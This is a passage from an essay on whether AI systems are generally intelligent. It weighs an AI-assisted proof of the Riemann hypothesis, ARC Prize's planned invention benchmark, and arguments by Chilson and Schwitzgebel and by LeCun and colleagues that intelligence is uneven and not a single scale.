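Alpöge had said that a written version of the proof would run to more than 250,000 pages, which Marcus cites as a sign of inelegance. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge later admitted to padding the proof because he found big numbers funny. The real figure is about 60,000 pages, and Alpöge expects that most of them are unnecessary.

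Marcus compares the proof to Deep Blue's victory over the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, which didn't lead to much outside chess. The comparison understates Claude's range, since Deep Blue could only play chess and Claude models also write software and run errands on the web. His point about checking is stronger. Lean can confirm a proof, and its library holds over two million lines of mathematics that people spent years writing, but medicine and business have nothing similar. The mathematician Kit Yates says in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) that AI has overtaken people in arguably the hardest kind of thinking. Even if he is right about mathematics, it doesn't follow that AI is close to overtaking people elsewhere. Williams raises the possibility that models can solve the hardest maths problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

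The case is encouraging for automated AI research because Claude contributed ideas that surprised an expert, in a field where good ideas are scarce. But it provides almost no evidence about whether AI can do the slow learning that such research also requires. Alpöge did that learning himself, spending years collecting tools for a problem he wasn't ready to attempt, and no AI system has had the opportunity to do that.

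### A test of invention

Riemann posed his hypothesis, and generations of mathematicians agreed that it was important. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) suggests that the larger change will come when AI helps people find questions nobody had thought to ask. ARC Prize seems to have a similar idea. Faisal reports that the organization plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027 to test the "invention gap", its term for tasks that require new ideas and not just known ones. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, describe the planned benchmark as a test of open-ended innovation.

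ARC Prize thinks AI showed in 2026 that it can work exhaustively through open problems once someone has formalised them. ARC Prize attributes the Riemann proof to the same skills that ARC-AGI-3 tests, which are finding a goal, planning, remembering and exploring. It considers invention a further ability, and thinks neither the games nor the proof settles whether AI has it. This may slightly underrate Claude, given the √*X* suggestion.

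Tests of invention are hard to build. If the designers write down the correct answer in advance, they have already had the idea, so the test can only show whether a machine can come up with it again. They could instead score what an invention does. For example, a game could reward any device that moves water uphill, including devices its designers never imagined. A judge would still have to decide whether a design was new or only unfamiliar to them, which would be hard with a model trained on most of what people have written, because its training data would include more designs than any judge has seen.

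A low first score on ARC-AGI-4 would support premise 2 for invention, but it would be very little evidence for premise 4, because scores can rise quickly. Faisal reports that on the private test set for ARC-AGI-2, an earlier benchmark of puzzles, the winning score in ARC Prize's contest rose from 24% in 2025 to 91% in 2026. Sceptics would also need to test children, because premise 1 might be false. Four-year-olds have plenty of ideas that are new to them, but people of any age rarely have ideas that are new to everybody.

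### Strange intelligence

Sceptics take failure at an easy task as a sign that a system can't be very intelligent. That makes sense if intelligence is a single scale, because a machine that ranks below children can't be near the top. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject the idea of a single scale. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are a great many possible goals and environments, and no neutral way to weight them.

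The weight given to each skill can decide whether an AI system or a child scores higher overall. Suppose an AI system scores 95 for mathematics and 10 for housework, while a ten-year-old scores 20 and 80. If the two skills count equally, the AI system is ahead by 52.5 to 50. If housework counts for 60% of the total, the child is ahead by 56 to 44, although their scores for each skill are the same as before.

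Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange" because AI combines abilities and failures in ways we aren't used to. An image classifier may mistake a strawberry for a poodle, but people fall for optical illusions and don't conclude that they lack general intelligence. A childish mistake on one task therefore doesn't disprove great ability. A high IQ score or a proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't establish broad ability either, so Yudkowsky and LeCun would each have to concede part of their position.

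The rule is about single tasks and small groups of tasks, but many failures together can support a broader conclusion. If robots fail at chores in many homes and in many ways, it is sensible to conclude that they are bad at chores, but not that the models behind them are bad at designing experiments. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to stay uneven, and think that systems with superhuman strengths and odd weaknesses are much more likely than a superintelligence that beats people at virtually everything. This is only limited reassurance, because a system that never met Bostrom's definition could still do most AI research, or break into most computers, while being worse than a child at folding a towel.

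Researchers at New York University disagree about whether AI is already general. Andrew Gordon Wilson, who works on machine learning there, thinks it has met a common-sense definition of general intelligence. That view is easy to defend if "general" means competent at many unrelated things, because the same few models write software, prove theorems and learn unfamiliar games.

LeCun, who also works there, rejects the word even for people. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), he, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues argue that evolution specialised us for surviving in the physical world, and that we feel general because we can't see what we are missing. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human chess player ever, whom an ordinary chess program beats easily. They say he is good at chess only by human standards. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind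 and Elon Musk replied that a brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has unlimited amounts of any of these.

They would replace the goal of general intelligence with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", a system that can learn to exceed people at anything important they do, and can also do useful things they can't. As in LeCun's own account of intelligence, the measure is how quickly the system learns a new task, so matching his ten-year-old is no longer a stage that machines have to pass through. The definition also changes premise 3. If housework counts as important, a machine that could never learn to load a dishwasher would fail LeCun's standard for superhuman intelligence, even if it had automated all of AI research.
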